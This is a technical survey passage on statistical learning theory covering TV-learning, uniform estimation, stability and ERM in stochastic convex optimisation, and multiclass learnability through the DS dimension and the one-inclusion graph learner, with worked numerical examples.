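A learner faces only one target, so it hardly needs accurate distances between all pairs of hypotheses. Hopkins and colleagues consider two ways of asking for less. In strong TV-learning, the learner returns estimated distances together with a set G of hypotheses that it vouches for. With probability at least 1 − δ, all distances between members of G must be accurate to within ε, and any hypothesis fixed in advance must belong to G with probability at least 1 − δ. Weak TV-learning requires only that such a set exist. It may depend on the true distribution, so the learner need not know which of its estimates are good. (The published version of 2025, by the same Hopkins and colleagues, calls these intermediate and weak density estimation.)

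Their "sandwich theorem" covers families with a common bound on metric entropy:

strong TV-learning ⇒ PAC learning ⇒ weak TV-learning

Neither arrow can be reversed in general, although all three are equivalent when every distribution is allowed.

The first arrow holds because a learner can use the estimated distances to build a small cover of G, then choose the member that makes the fewest mistakes on fresh labelled examples. For the second arrow, the learner again runs the PAC algorithm on one unlabelled sample with every labelling that H allows. It represents each hypothesis h by the algorithm's output on h's own labels, and uses fresh inputs to estimate the distances between these representatives. For any fixed h, the representative is probably close to h, but the learner can't tell for which hypotheses the algorithm failed.

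The unlearnable family of the D_i shows that the second arrow cannot be reversed. To decide whether j is the special position i, the learner checks whether more than a third of the sampled inputs have a 0 there. The functions f_j and f_k disagree with probability p_j(1 − p_k) + p_k(1 − p_j) if neither j nor k is special, and with probability 1/2 if one of them is. The estimate for a pair is therefore exactly right whenever the check is right about both positions, and a number of examples proportional to log(1/δ) is enough for any fixed position. But infinitely many other positions pass the check by chance, so a learner that has to name the special position can't tell it from them.

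### One bit of a noisy string

For the first arrow, Hopkins and colleagues construct a class that is learnable but not strongly TV-learnable. The family has one distribution for each possible hidden string of k bits. Each input is a copy of the hidden string with each bit flipped independently with probability ρ. H has k hypotheses, the i-th of which returns the i-th bit of the input.

Suppose inputs have a trillion bits, ρ = 0.1, and the learner sees ten labelled examples. The target returns one particular bit, which equals its hidden value 90% of the time. The learner can therefore always answer with the more common label, without finding out which bit the target returns. Its error is 10% unless noise has flipped the target bit in at least half of the examples, which happens with probability below 0.2%.

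The sample is not enough to estimate every hypothesis's error accurately. Two hypotheses disagree on 18% of inputs if their hidden bits are equal and on 82% if they differ. About 35% of the bits show their true hidden value in all ten examples. But about 100 of the trillion show the wrong value in all ten, and the sample gives no way to distinguish those 100 from the 350 billion that are right. An estimator that takes the observed values as correct is therefore off by 64 percentage points on each of the 100. One that always answers 50% is off by 32 points on every hypothesis. Except with negligible probability, no function of the sample can get the error on the worst hypothesis below 32 points.

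Strong TV-learning lets the learner leave doubtful bits out of G, but this doesn't help enough. If every fixed hypothesis must belong to G with probability at least 7/8, then G contains at least half of the bits with probability at least 3/4. The safest half consists of the bits that varied least. Only 35% didn't vary at all, so that half includes all of these, among them the 100 or so that are wrong. Accurate distances within G would show which of its hidden bits are equal, so the learner would have to recover half of the hidden string without a mistake, apart from one guess.

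With a fixed k and ρ, more examples would eventually solve the problem. Hopkins and colleagues therefore combine strings of every length k, with a noise level of order (ln ln k)/ln k, so that k can be read from each input. For a target error of ε, predicting the majority label is enough on strings with noise below ε. The remaining strings have at most about (1/ε)^(1/ε) bits, up to constants in the exponent, so ERM works for them. About log(1/δ)/ε² examples are enough for both cases, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε. Strong TV-learning, however, needs at least on the order of (ln k)/ln(1/ρ) examples even for an accuracy of 1/6. This number grows without limit as k increases, so no fixed sample size is enough for every k.

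In the example with finite sets, the empirical error was a bad estimator but a cover provided a good one, so one could still defend uniform convergence by changing the estimator. That defence fails for the noisy strings, where the class is learnable even though no estimator is accurate for all hypotheses at once. The algorithm-dependent version of uniform convergence still holds, because on long strings the learner returns one of two constant answers, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to both.

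### Beyond the sample average

Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025), in *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*, study estimation separately from learning. They consider an infinite list of yes-or-no quantities, such as whether each hypothesis in a list errs on a given example. They ask when some estimator can approximate all the means at once, meaning that its largest error tends to zero as the sample grows.

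The sample average can fail at this even in a simple case. Suppose that every quantity is an independent fair coin toss and that the estimator knows this, so it can answer 1/2 throughout and be exactly right. On any finite sample, infinitely many of the coins will have come up heads every time, so the largest error of the sample average is 1/2 at every sample size. Devale and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Cohen and Kontorovich on when the sample average works for independent quantities. The j-th mean must fall at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/j. The probabilities p_j = 1/log₂(j + 255) fall much more slowly, which is why there were always chance matches in the unlearnable family.

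Other estimators can use information about the family. Each distribution has a list of means, one for each quantity. If the family is countable, the estimator can go through these lists in a fixed order and return the first one whose first n means are all within √(3 ln n/n) of the sample averages. Only finitely many wrong lists come before the right one, and the sample eventually rules them out. Devale and colleagues extend this to every family whose lists of means can be covered by countably many balls of radius ε, for every ε > 0, where the distance between two lists is the largest difference between corresponding means.

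The unlearnable family of the D_i is countable, so this method works for it. This doesn't contradict its unlearnability, because the number of examples may now depend on i. A learner that tries the positions in order eventually settles on the right one, and its error on any single task tends to zero, but no one can say in advance how long that will take.

A countable cover isn't necessary either. In one example, the quantities are independent and arranged in an infinite binary tree. Those along one unknown branch have mean 2/3, and all others have mean 1/3. There are uncountably many branches, and any two give lists of means that differ by 1/3 somewhere. Yet the estimator can average the sample means along each branch, and in the limit only the true branch gives 2/3. If each mean can instead be 1/3 or 2/3 regardless of the others, no estimator works, because each mean has to be estimated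 separately, like each hidden bit of the noisy string.

How much these cleverer estimators gain is disputed. Cohen, Kontorovich and Weiss (2025), in *The Empirical Mean is Minimax Optimal for Local Glivenko-Cantelli*, found that when the quantities are independent, arbitrary estimators can neither handle more distributions than the sample average nor reach faster rates, provided that they may not exploit "infinite-dimensional pathologies". The fair coins and the tree look artificial, but what counts as a pathology depends on what one knows about the family, and uniform estimation was meant to allow estimators that use such knowledge. Devale and colleagues also proved that combining countably many estimable families gives an estimable family, which settled a conjecture of Cohen and colleagues. No condition that is both necessary and sufficient for estimability is known yet.

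### The search for a general condition

The entropy conjecture has been refuted, and Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, proved that no single number can determine which classes are learnable over which families in the way VC dimension does for distribution-free learning, where the dimension, ε and δ together bound the sample size.

The argument uses distributions that put probability 1 − η on one point and spread the rest evenly over 2m others, with every labelling allowed. Getting the error below η/8 takes at least m examples. The argument then combines infinitely many such problems, with η = 8/k and a freely chosen m for the k-th. The combination is learnable because only finitely many of the problems matter at a given accuracy, but the m's can be chosen so that the sample size grows faster than any given function of 1/ε. A dimension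 with whole-number values would give only one bound for each value, and for any such list of bounds there is a learnable problem whose sample size eventually outgrows each of them.

The 2023 preprint presented this as an answer to the question Benedek and Itai had left open. Lechner and Ben-David (2024), in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes*, claimed less, noting that the result excludes only scale-invariant characterisations, which use one condition for all accuracies. Metric entropy sets a separate condition for each ε, and a characterisation that replaces it might do the same. Lechner and Ben-David (2026), in *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning*, then ruled out scale-sensitive combinatorial characterisations too, but for a different task, estimating the probability distribution itself. The question is still open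 for classification over a known family of distributions.

The model becomes more tractable if the guarantee can depend on the input distribution but must still hold for all targets at once. Hanneke, Moran and Thiessen (2025) determined which learning rates are possible in this relaxed model in *Marginal-Nonuniform PAC Learnability*. For the original model, Hopkins and colleagues suggest either finding natural families for which uniform estimation is necessary after all, or studying stability or sample compression instead of estimating errors. Stability and sample compression characterise learnability in some other settings where uniform convergence fails.

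## Minimising an average convex loss

Stochastic convex optimisation is the standard example of a problem where stability can explain learning but uniform convergence cannot. Given only a sample of the losses, the learner has to find a point w with low average loss in a ball of radius B around the origin. The ball can have d dimensions or infinitely many. Each example z defines a loss f(w; z) at every point w in the ball. T(w) and E(w) are again the true and empirical loss of w, now measured by f, and w* is the point with the lowest true loss.

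The losses are convex, so between any two points the loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at those points. They are also L-Lipschitz, so moving w by a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr. The numerical examples below use B = L = 1.

In the special case of fitting a linear predictor with bounded weights and inputs and a convex Lipschitz loss, uniform convergence holds with a gap of order 1/√n in any dimension. It also holds for other convex losses, but the known bound on the gap is about √(d/n) in dimension d. In *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues showed that the dimension cannot be removed from this bound, even though the problem can be learned at the rate 1/√n in any dimension.

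### A coordinate that is never switched on

In their example, each sample switches each coordinate of w on or off by a separate fair coin toss, and the loss is the length of the switched-on part of w. For instance, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and only the second coordinate is on, the loss is 0.8. The best point is the origin, where the loss is always zero.

With 20 samples, a given coordinate is off in all of them with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million. Among five million coordinates, we expect about 4.8 to be off in every sample, and the probability of at least one is about 99%. The unit vector along such a coordinate has zero empirical loss, but its true loss is 1/2 because a fresh sample switches the coordinate on half the time. An ERM rule may return this vector. In infinitely many dimensions, some coordinate is almost surely off in all n samples, so even one-sided uniform convergence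 fails at every sample size.

ERM could also return the origin here, so its failure might depend on which of the points that minimise the empirical loss it picks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues removed the choice by adding 0.01 × Σ 2^−i (w_i − 1)² to the loss, where w_i is the i-th coordinate of w. This term pulls each coordinate slightly towards 1. Nothing opposes the pull on a coordinate that is off in every sample, so without the ball the minimiser would set that coordinate to 1 and have a length of at least 1. Within the ball, the unique minimiser therefore lies on the boundary. Every point there has a true loss of at least 1/2, while the origin's is 0.01.

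This doesn't contradict the equivalence of learnability and uniform convergence for classification, because the example doesn't involve predicting labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that for a supervised loss to be convex in w for both positive and negative labels, the prediction essentially has to be linear in w, and uniform convergence then holds. The example is closer to finding the centre of a cloud of data points with missing entries. In its general form, the loss is the length of the switched-on part of w − x, where x is a data point. In the simple version, x is always 0.

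### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent learns every problem of this kind. It starts at the origin and uses each example once. At step i it computes the gradient g_i of the loss on the i-th example at w_i and moves to w_i − ηg_i, where η is the step size. If that point is outside the ball, it moves to the nearest point in the ball. Where the loss has a kink and the gradient is undefined, g_i can be any subgradient, meaning the slope of a linear function that touches the loss at w_i and is nowhere above it. The output is the average of the points w_1, …, w_n.

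The proof follows the distance to w*. Returning to the ball never increases this distance, so

‖w_{i+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_i − w*‖² − 2η g_i·(w_i − w*) + η²L²

By convexity, g_i·(w_i − w*) is at least f(w_i; z_i) − f(w*; z_i). Adding up the n inequalities bounds the average of these differences by B²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2, which equals BL/√n when η = B/(L√n). Since w_i depends only on earlier examples, it is independent of z_i, so the expected value of f(w_i; z_i) is the expected true loss of w_i. By convexity, the true loss of the averaged point is at most the average of the true losses. The expected excess loss of the averaged point is therefore at most BL/√n.

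For 10,000 examples, that is 0.01, even with five million coordinates. The proof does not compare the empirical and true losses of the output. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) describes the method as minimising the true loss directly, which is why it can take only as many steps as there are examples.

### A penalty on the squared norm

ERM also works if the learner adds a penalty and minimises E(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². In the coordinate example, the unit vector along the unseen coordinate now has a penalty of λ/2, so the learner returns the origin. Uniform convergence still fails for the penalised loss, because the penalty adds the same amount to the true and empirical loss of every point and so leaves the gap between them unchanged. A vector of length t along the unseen coordinate has a gap of t/2, however small t is, so the gap doesn't vanish even in a small neighbourhood of the best point.

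Restricting the learner to a smaller ball would not work here, although a penalty often serves as a substitute for doing so. If x is always the origin, ERM over a ball of radius r may return a point with a true loss of r/2. If x is always the unit vector along the first coordinate, no point in the smaller ball has a loss below (1 − r)/2. For any r, at least one of these two values is 1/4 or more. A penalty with a small λ handles both cases. In the second, moving towards x lowers the empirical loss at a rate equal to the share of samples with the first coordinate on, usually about 1/2, so the learner reaches x as long as λ is below that share.

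The penalised problem also shows that Vapnik's "strict consistency" excludes more than contrived cases. Suppose λ = 1/2 and we discard every point with a true loss below 0.1. A vector of length 0.2 along the unseen coordinate remains, with a true loss of 0.11 and an empirical loss of 0.01. The lowest empirical loss among the remaining points is therefore at most 0.01, so it doesn't converge to 0.1 as strict consistency requires. Yet ERM on the penalised loss succeeds, and no single point has the lowest loss on every example.

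### Stability bounds the gap

The penalty works because it makes the learner stable. Let A(S) be the point that algorithm A returns on the sample S, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with its i-th example z_i replaced by another, z′_i. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if

| f(A(S); z) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z) | ≤ β

for every sample, every replacement and every test example z. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced this strong form of stability in 2002.

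To see that it bounds the generalisation gap, draw z′_i independently from the same distribution as the sample. The expected true loss of A(S) is the expected value of f(A(S); z′_i), since z′_i is fresh. The expected loss of A(S) on its own example z_i equals the expected value of f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′_i), because exchanging z_i and z′_i changes nothing in distribution. Averaging over i gives

expected gap = average over i of the expected value of [ f(A(S); z′_i) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′_i) ]

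and the right-hand side is at most β. The proof involves no hypotheses other than the ones the algorithm returns. Because this is an equation, an algorithm has a small expected gap exactly when it is stable in this averaged sense.

For penalised ERM, let r be the distance between the minimisers for S and S⁽ⁱ⁾. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so the objective for S is at least λr²/2 higher at the minimiser for S⁽ⁱ⁾ than at its own minimiser. But the two objectives differ in only one of n examples, so this gap is at most 2Lr/n. So r ≤ 4L/(λn), and the loss on any example changes by at most β = 4L²/(λn).

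The penalty adds at most λB²/2, so the expected excess loss is at most λB²/2 + 4L²/(λn). A larger λ makes the learner more stable but pulls it further from w*. The bound is smallest at λ = √8·L/(B√n), where it is about 2.8·BL/√n, or 0.028·BL with 10,000 examples. This is the same rate as for stochastic gradient descent, with a slightly larger constant.

### Which problems have a stable learner

In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the connection to Vapnik's general setting, which allows any hypothesis class and any bounded loss. They use a slightly weaker form of stability, which requires the change in loss on any test example to be small only on average over the n positions i. A problem is learnable, with one guaranteed rate for all distributions, if and only if some algorithm is stable in this sense and its empirical loss approaches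 the minimum under every distribution. Both conditions are needed. An algorithm that ignores its data, for example, is perfectly stable but need not have a low empirical loss.

One direction repeats the calculation for penalised ERM, since the excess loss is at most the stability constant plus the excess empirical loss. For the other direction, take any algorithm that learns and run it on only √n of the n examples. Replacing an unused example has no effect, so the new algorithm is stable with a constant of order 1/√n. It still learns, and the gap between its true and empirical loss is small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that in any learnable problem the lowest empirical loss approaches the lowest true loss, even if ERM itself fails. The new algorithm's empirical loss must therefore be close to the minimum.

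The theorem gives little information about learning rates. The stable algorithm in the proof uses only √n of its n examples, such as a thousand out of a million, so an excess loss that would be of order 1/√n with all the examples is of order n^−1/4 instead.

The theorem also does not imply that every successful learner is stable. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, show that after one pass of stochastic gradient descent with η of order 1/√n, the empirical loss can exceed its minimum by a constant. The true loss is still close to its minimum, so the algorithm does much worse on its own training examples than on new ones. Earlier work had shown this only in much higher dimensions, whereas their problem has about n dimensions, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

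Because stability equals the expected gap, the algorithm cannot be stable on this problem. Two-sided uniform convergence also fails, even over only the algorithm's own outputs. Showing this failure for the linear classifier trained by gradient descent required altering the sample, but here the original sample is enough. A one-sided bound could still hold, since the error is in the harmless direction.

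### How many examples ERM needs

The coordinate example needs about 2ⁿ dimensions to make ERM fail on n samples, so it left open whether a number of samples logarithmic in d might be enough for ERM. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) ruled this out with directions that need not be perpendicular. In d dimensions there are at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors with every two at least 60 degrees apart. Each sample is a random subset of these vectors that includes each one with probability 1/2, and the loss of w is the larger of 1/2 and the highest v·w among the included vectors v.

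If n is at most d/6, then with probability above 1/2, some vector is in none of the samples. That vector has an empirical loss of 1/2, which is the minimum, but a true loss of 3/4. For 20 samples, 120 dimensions are enough, whereas the coordinate example needs about a million for a comparable chance of failure.

Feldman adapted the construction to an accuracy ε. Uniform convergence needs at least on the order of d/ε² examples, which matches the known upper bound up to logarithms. For ERM, he could prove a lower bound of only order d/ε. He included each vector with probability 2ε, so it takes about d/ε examples to see them all, and an unseen vector has an excess loss of ε. The dependence on d remains even if the losses are smooth or a penalty is added on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. If the losses are bounded but not Lipschitz, ERM can fail at every sample size in just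 two dimensions.

Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) closed the gap in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* by proving that about d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough for every ERM rule. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Requirement | Examples needed | With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 10 billion |
| Every ERM rule succeeds | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100 million |
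| Some algorithm succeeds | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The uniform convergence bound falls like √(d/n), while the excess loss of the worst ERM rule falls like d/n + 1/√n. So uniform convergence gives the wrong rate even for ERM, which it was meant to explain.

Carmon and colleagues explain the difference with coins. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from one with probability 1/2 − ε, but only about 1/ε to distinguish probability ε from 2ε. To use this, they subtract from each loss its tangent at w*. The remainder is never negative, because a convex function lies above its tangents. If w* is inside the ball, the expected loss has zero slope there, so the expected remainder at w equals the excess loss of w. A point with an excess loss of 2ε therefore has an empirical remainder below ε with probability at most exp(−cεn), for some constant c. A union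 bound over a cover of the ball with about (1/ε)ᵈ points gives the d/ε term. The tangents are linear, so their averages converge at the rate 1/√n in any dimension, which gives the 1/ε² term.

So the proof still needs a bound that holds for all points at once, but this bound is one-sided and applies to the remainder, instead of being two-sided and applying to the loss. The advantage over uniform convergence also depends on the shape of the domain. Feldman notes that on a cube instead of a ball, with the Lipschitz condition adjusted to match, every algorithm needs about d/ε² examples.

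### When every near-minimiser fails

In Feldman's problem, the origin is a good ERM solution, so a typical minimiser might still do well. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) gives a problem in 6n dimensions where, with probability at least 1/2, the minimiser is unique and has constant excess loss. Every point whose empirical loss is within order n^−3/2 of the minimum also fails. One group of coordinates records which examples are in the sample, and a convex term uses these to push a second group towards a vector that none of the sampled losses penalises.

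With 10,000 examples, n^−3/2 is one millionth. Penalised ERM succeeds with an empirical loss that may be about 1/√n, or 0.01, above the minimum. Nobody knows whether all near-minimisers can also fail when their empirical loss exceeds the minimum by an amount between these two values.

This is relevant to the proposal that most neural-network solutions that fit the data may generalise, whichever algorithm finds them. Burla and Livni acknowledge that we can't infer anything about typical problems from one bad one. But they argue that stochastic gradient descent and penalised ERM succeed on every convex problem, so a property of typical minimisers can't explain their success.

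### Full batches and repeated passes

Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient of the average loss over all n examples at every step. After t steps of size η, its empirical loss is within about η + 1/(ηt) of the minimum. In 2020, Bassily and colleagues used stability to bound its generalisation gap by a constant times η√t + ηt/n. Later work proved lower bounds in dimensions exponential in n. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) reduced the dimension to quadratic in n, and Livni then reduced it to linear. For any choice of η and t, the excess loss on some problem is at least of order η√t + 1/(ηt), capped at a constant.

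The product of these two terms is 1/√t, so reducing both to 1/√n takes about n² steps, and the upper bound shows that n² steps of size n^−3/2 are enough. With 10,000 examples, that is 100 million steps of 10,000 gradients each, or a trillion gradients. One pass of stochastic gradient descent has a guarantee of the same order after 10,000 gradients. Burla and Livni proved that training for too long can also increase the excess loss. When ηt exceeds √n, the excess loss can be of order √(ηt/n^1.5), which reaches a constant when ηt is about n^1.5.

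Stochastic gradient descent can do much worse after a second pass through the data. Vansover-Hager and colleagues proved that from the end of the second pass onwards, its worst-case excess loss is also of order η√t + 1/(ηt). With a step size of η = 1/√n, the excess loss is guaranteed to be of order 1/√n after the first pass, but can be constant after the second. Another fixed step size helps only partly. The two terms balance at η = t^−3/4, where their sum is of order t^−1/4, so the best guarantee after two passes is of order n^−1/4. Leaving out constants, that is about 0.1 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 after one pass.

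In the worst-case problem, the point stays near the origin during the first pass, and tiny displacements record the examples. Once all of them are recorded, later gradients can move the point towards a vector that is missing from every sampled loss. This can't happen during the first pass, because each new example is independent of the current point. Stability bounds match the true worst case for the later passes, so they explain those passes but not the first.

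The proven effect is small. For 34 or more passes, the constant in their proof is about 1/24,000, which is smaller than 1/√n until n exceeds half a billion. The theorem is also a worst-case result that covers only losses with kinks. In linear regression, by contrast, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that repeated passes help. The error after a single pass grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest variance of the inputs along their principal directions, and repeated passes remove this dependence. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) obtains the optimal rate of 1/√n for any number of passes in a convex setting, using a step size inversely proportional to the number of steps.

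### Stability and deep networks

Uniform stability is too strong a requirement for the networks that fit random labels. The small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy in the random-label experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. The equation for the expected gap then implies that changing one training example changes the error on that example by the same amount on average. Uniform stability has to hold for every sample, including randomly labelled ones, so β is at least about 0.9 for this training procedure and the resulting bound is useless even for real labels.

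Averaged stability can differ between real and random labels because it depends on the distribution. On real labels it was about 14 points for the same network. But this is just the gap between training and test accuracy, so explaining it requires deriving the small value from the training procedure and the data, not just measuring it. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that uniform stability is usually intractable to compute for deep networks, because it requires a worst case over all neighbouring datasets and test examples. Researchers have therefore relied on mathematical properties of the algorithm and the loss. The proof for penalised ERM, for instance, uses convexity, which the loss of a deep network lacks.

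*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which a deep network is stable if it fits the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Ordinary training does not necessarily find such a network.

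## Classification with very many labels, undefined points or altered inputs

The coordinate example in convex optimisation didn't involve predicting labels. In classification, learnability and uniform convergence coincide for any fixed number of labels, whether two or a thousand. But when the number of labels is unlimited, as in predicting the folded shape of a protein, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance, a problem can be learnable without uniform convergence. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) gives an example that needs only elementary arithmetic.

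### Hypotheses that name a set

For each set A of inputs, the class H contains a hypothesis h_A that outputs the name of A on every input in A and a star on every other input. A single example labelled with a name therefore identifies the hypothesis. If A is empty, h_A always outputs a star.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely inputs, the correct label is always a star, and the learner sees 100 examples. Let A be the set of all inputs missing from the sample. h_A outputs a star on every training example, so its empirical error is zero, but it outputs a name on at least 9,900 inputs, so its true error is at least 99%. Even one-sided uniform convergence therefore fails, and an ERM rule may return this hypothesis. An ERM rule that always returns such a hypothesis needs about 30,000 examples to get its error down to 5%, because it has to see 95% of the inputs.

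Another ERM rule returns the all-star hypothesis until a name appears in the sample, and then returns the hypothesis with that name. If the target is h_A, this rule can be wrong only on inputs in A, and only if the sample contains none of them. Its error can exceed 5% only if A has a probability above 5% and none of the 100 examples are in A. The chance of that is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. 59 examples are enough for 95% confidence, however many inputs there are. In general, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples suffice.

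In binary classification, the sample sizes that different ERM rules need for the same class differ by at most a factor of about ln(1/ε). An ERM rule does badly only if H contains hypotheses that are right on the sample and wrong elsewhere. Suppose that for every subset of some d points, H contains a hypothesis that agrees with the target on exactly that subset. With two labels, there is only one wrong label for each point, so these hypotheses produce all 2ᵈ labelings. H then shatters the d points, and every learner needs many examples. With many labels, each of these hypotheses can have its own wrong label. If one of them were the target, a learner would soon see that label in the sample and could identify the hypothesis from it.

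The graph dimension is the largest d for which such hypotheses exist, where any labelling of the d points may serve as the target. Daniely and colleagues proved that it determines how many examples the worst ERM rule needs, up to the same logarithmic factor. The Natarajan dimension has a stricter condition, requiring two labellings that differ at all d points and a hypothesis for every way of choosing between them point by point. In the example, the graph dimension is 10,000 and the Natarajan dimension is 1. With k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67 log₂ k times the Natarajan dimension, so a gap this wide needs an enormous number of labels, and the example has 2^10,000 + 1.

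Algorithm-dependent uniform convergence holds for the better ERM rule, which returns at most two hypotheses for any target. Daniely and colleagues proposed choosing ERM rules that return few hypotheses per target as a general principle, and conjectured that every class has an ERM rule that needs only about as many examples as expected from the Natarajan dimension.

### Leaving the class

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, found that this conjecture fails if we keep only the sets A that contain exactly half of the inputs. This removes the all-star hypothesis from the class. A learner can still return that hypothesis until a name appears, and it needs no more examples than before. ERM cannot return it, because ERM is a proper learner, meaning that it must return a member of the class.

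Let A be a random set of 5,000 of the 10,000 inputs, and draw the examples only from outside A, so that every label is a star. After 100 examples, a proper learner has seen about 100 inputs outside A and has no information to distinguish the other 9,900. It must return some h_B, which outputs a name on the 5,000 inputs in B. On average, B contains at least 49% of the inputs outside A, and h_B is wrong on all of those. No rule for choosing among the hypotheses that fit the sample can avoid this error. A similar class with infinitely many inputs is learnable, but not by any proper learner.

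### The one-inclusion graph

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced a learner in 1988 that is free to leave the class, and Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein extended it to many labels in 2006. To predict the label of a new input from n examples, it takes four steps:

1. List every pattern of labels that H can produce on the n training inputs and the new input together. Each pattern is a vertex of a graph.
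2. For each input, draw an edge around all patterns that differ only at that input. One edge may contain many patterns.
3. Without using the labels, pick a winner on every edge, so that the largest number of edges lost by any one pattern is as small as possible.
4. The training labels leave only the new input's label open, so they single out one edge. Predict the label that its winner gives to the new input.

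Suppose the set-naming class is defined on three inputs a, b and c, two of which are training inputs. If two of the labels are stars, the third is either a star or the name of the set containing only that input. The all-star pattern therefore shares one edge with each of the patterns for {a}, {b} and {c}. Every other edge contains only one pattern, because a name on either training input identifies the set.

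| Target | Edges lost if the stars win | Edges lost if the names win |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | 3 |
| {a}, {b} or {c} | 1 | 0 |
| Any larger set | 0 | 0 |

When the stars win, the largest number of losses is 1, the lowest possible. This choice gives the better ERM rule, while letting the names win gives the bad one.

The number of losses bounds the error because the training examples and the new one all come from the same distribution, so the hidden label is equally likely to belong to any of the n + 1 inputs. The learner is wrong exactly when the target loses the edge for the input whose label is hidden. If no pattern loses more than M edges, the expected error is at most M/(n + 1). For the set-naming class with 100 examples, this bound is 1/101, or about 1%. Like the proof that stability bounds the gap, this proof works by swapping examples, without comparing empirical and true errors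 across the class.

The learner also handles the half-size sets. For any 101 inputs, many of those hypotheses output a star on all 101, though none outputs a star everywhere. The learner may use different hypotheses to predict labels for different new inputs, which is how its predictions as a whole end up matching no hypothesis in the class.

### The DS dimension

The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension determines which classes this approach can learn. A pseudo-cube is a finite, non-empty set of patterns on d inputs in which every pattern has, for each input, a partner that differs from it only on that input. The DS dimension is the largest d for which H produces a pseudo-cube on some d inputs. With two labels, a pseudo-cube must contain all 2ᵈ patterns, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

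With more labels, a pseudo-cube can exist even though no choice of two labels per input gives all 2ᵈ combinations. Suppose the first of two inputs can be labelled a, b or c, the second can be labelled x, y or z, and the class produces the patterns ax, bx, by, cy, cz and az. These form a pseudo-cube because each pattern can be turned into another on the list by changing only its first letter, or only its second. The DS dimension is therefore 2. The Natarajan dimension is only 1, because the list doesn't contain all four combinations of any two first letters with any two second letters.

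A pseudo-cube is hard to learn for the same reason as a shattered set. Each pattern lies on d edges and shares each edge with at least one other pattern. A learner that sees all but one of the labels can narrow the target down to the k patterns on one edge, but its prediction is wrong for at least k − 1 of them, which is at least half. Averaged over the patterns, the learner is wrong on at least d/2 of a pattern's d edges, so it is wrong at least half the time when the target is a random pattern. A class of infinite DS dimension is therefore not learnable.

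Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) proved the converse in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, so a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. The graph alone gives only a weak learner. On d + 1 inputs, the winners can be picked so that no pattern loses more than d edges, which guarantees a correct answer only once in d + 1 times. The researchers combined several such learners to produce a short list of labels that probably contains the right one, and then learned to choose from the list. They also used a result from topology to construct a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension. This class shows that the Natarajan dimension does not determine what is learnable when the number of labels is unlimited, which settled a question from 1989.

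### How many examples are enough

The method of Brukhim and colleagues needed about (d^1.5 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the DS dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) reduced this to a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, which matches a known lower bound. For d = 100, the improvement is about tenfold.

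His proof confirms a 2014 conjecture by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz about the number of lost edges. It applies to any finite set W of patterns on n inputs, with the labels written as numbers. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) had shown that every function on W is a weighted sum of products, each of which involves the labels of at most d inputs. One can therefore choose |W| of these products that are linearly independent. If N_i is the number of edges for input i, including those with only one pattern, then at most N_i of the chosen products leave i out, because a product that doesn't involve i is constant on each of these edges. At least |W| − N_i of them therefore involve i, and |W| − N_i is also the number of losses on these edges, since each edge has one winner. Each product involves at most d inputs, so there are at most d|W| losses over all inputs, or d per pattern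 on average. Because this holds for every W, one can pick the winners so that no pattern loses more than d edges, whatever the sample size.

The expected error is then at most d/(n + 1). *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) shows that the learner can still do badly too often for an optimal high-confidence guarantee. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, solved this by running it on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1 and taking a majority vote. They bounded the average true error of these predictors, with high probability. The vote can be wrong only where at least half of them are, so its error is at most twice the average. Combined with Pabbaraju's result, this gives an error of at most

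9.64 × (d + ln(2/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The set-naming class has d = 1, so the formula requires about 900 examples for 5% error at 95% confidence, compared with 59 by the direct argument.

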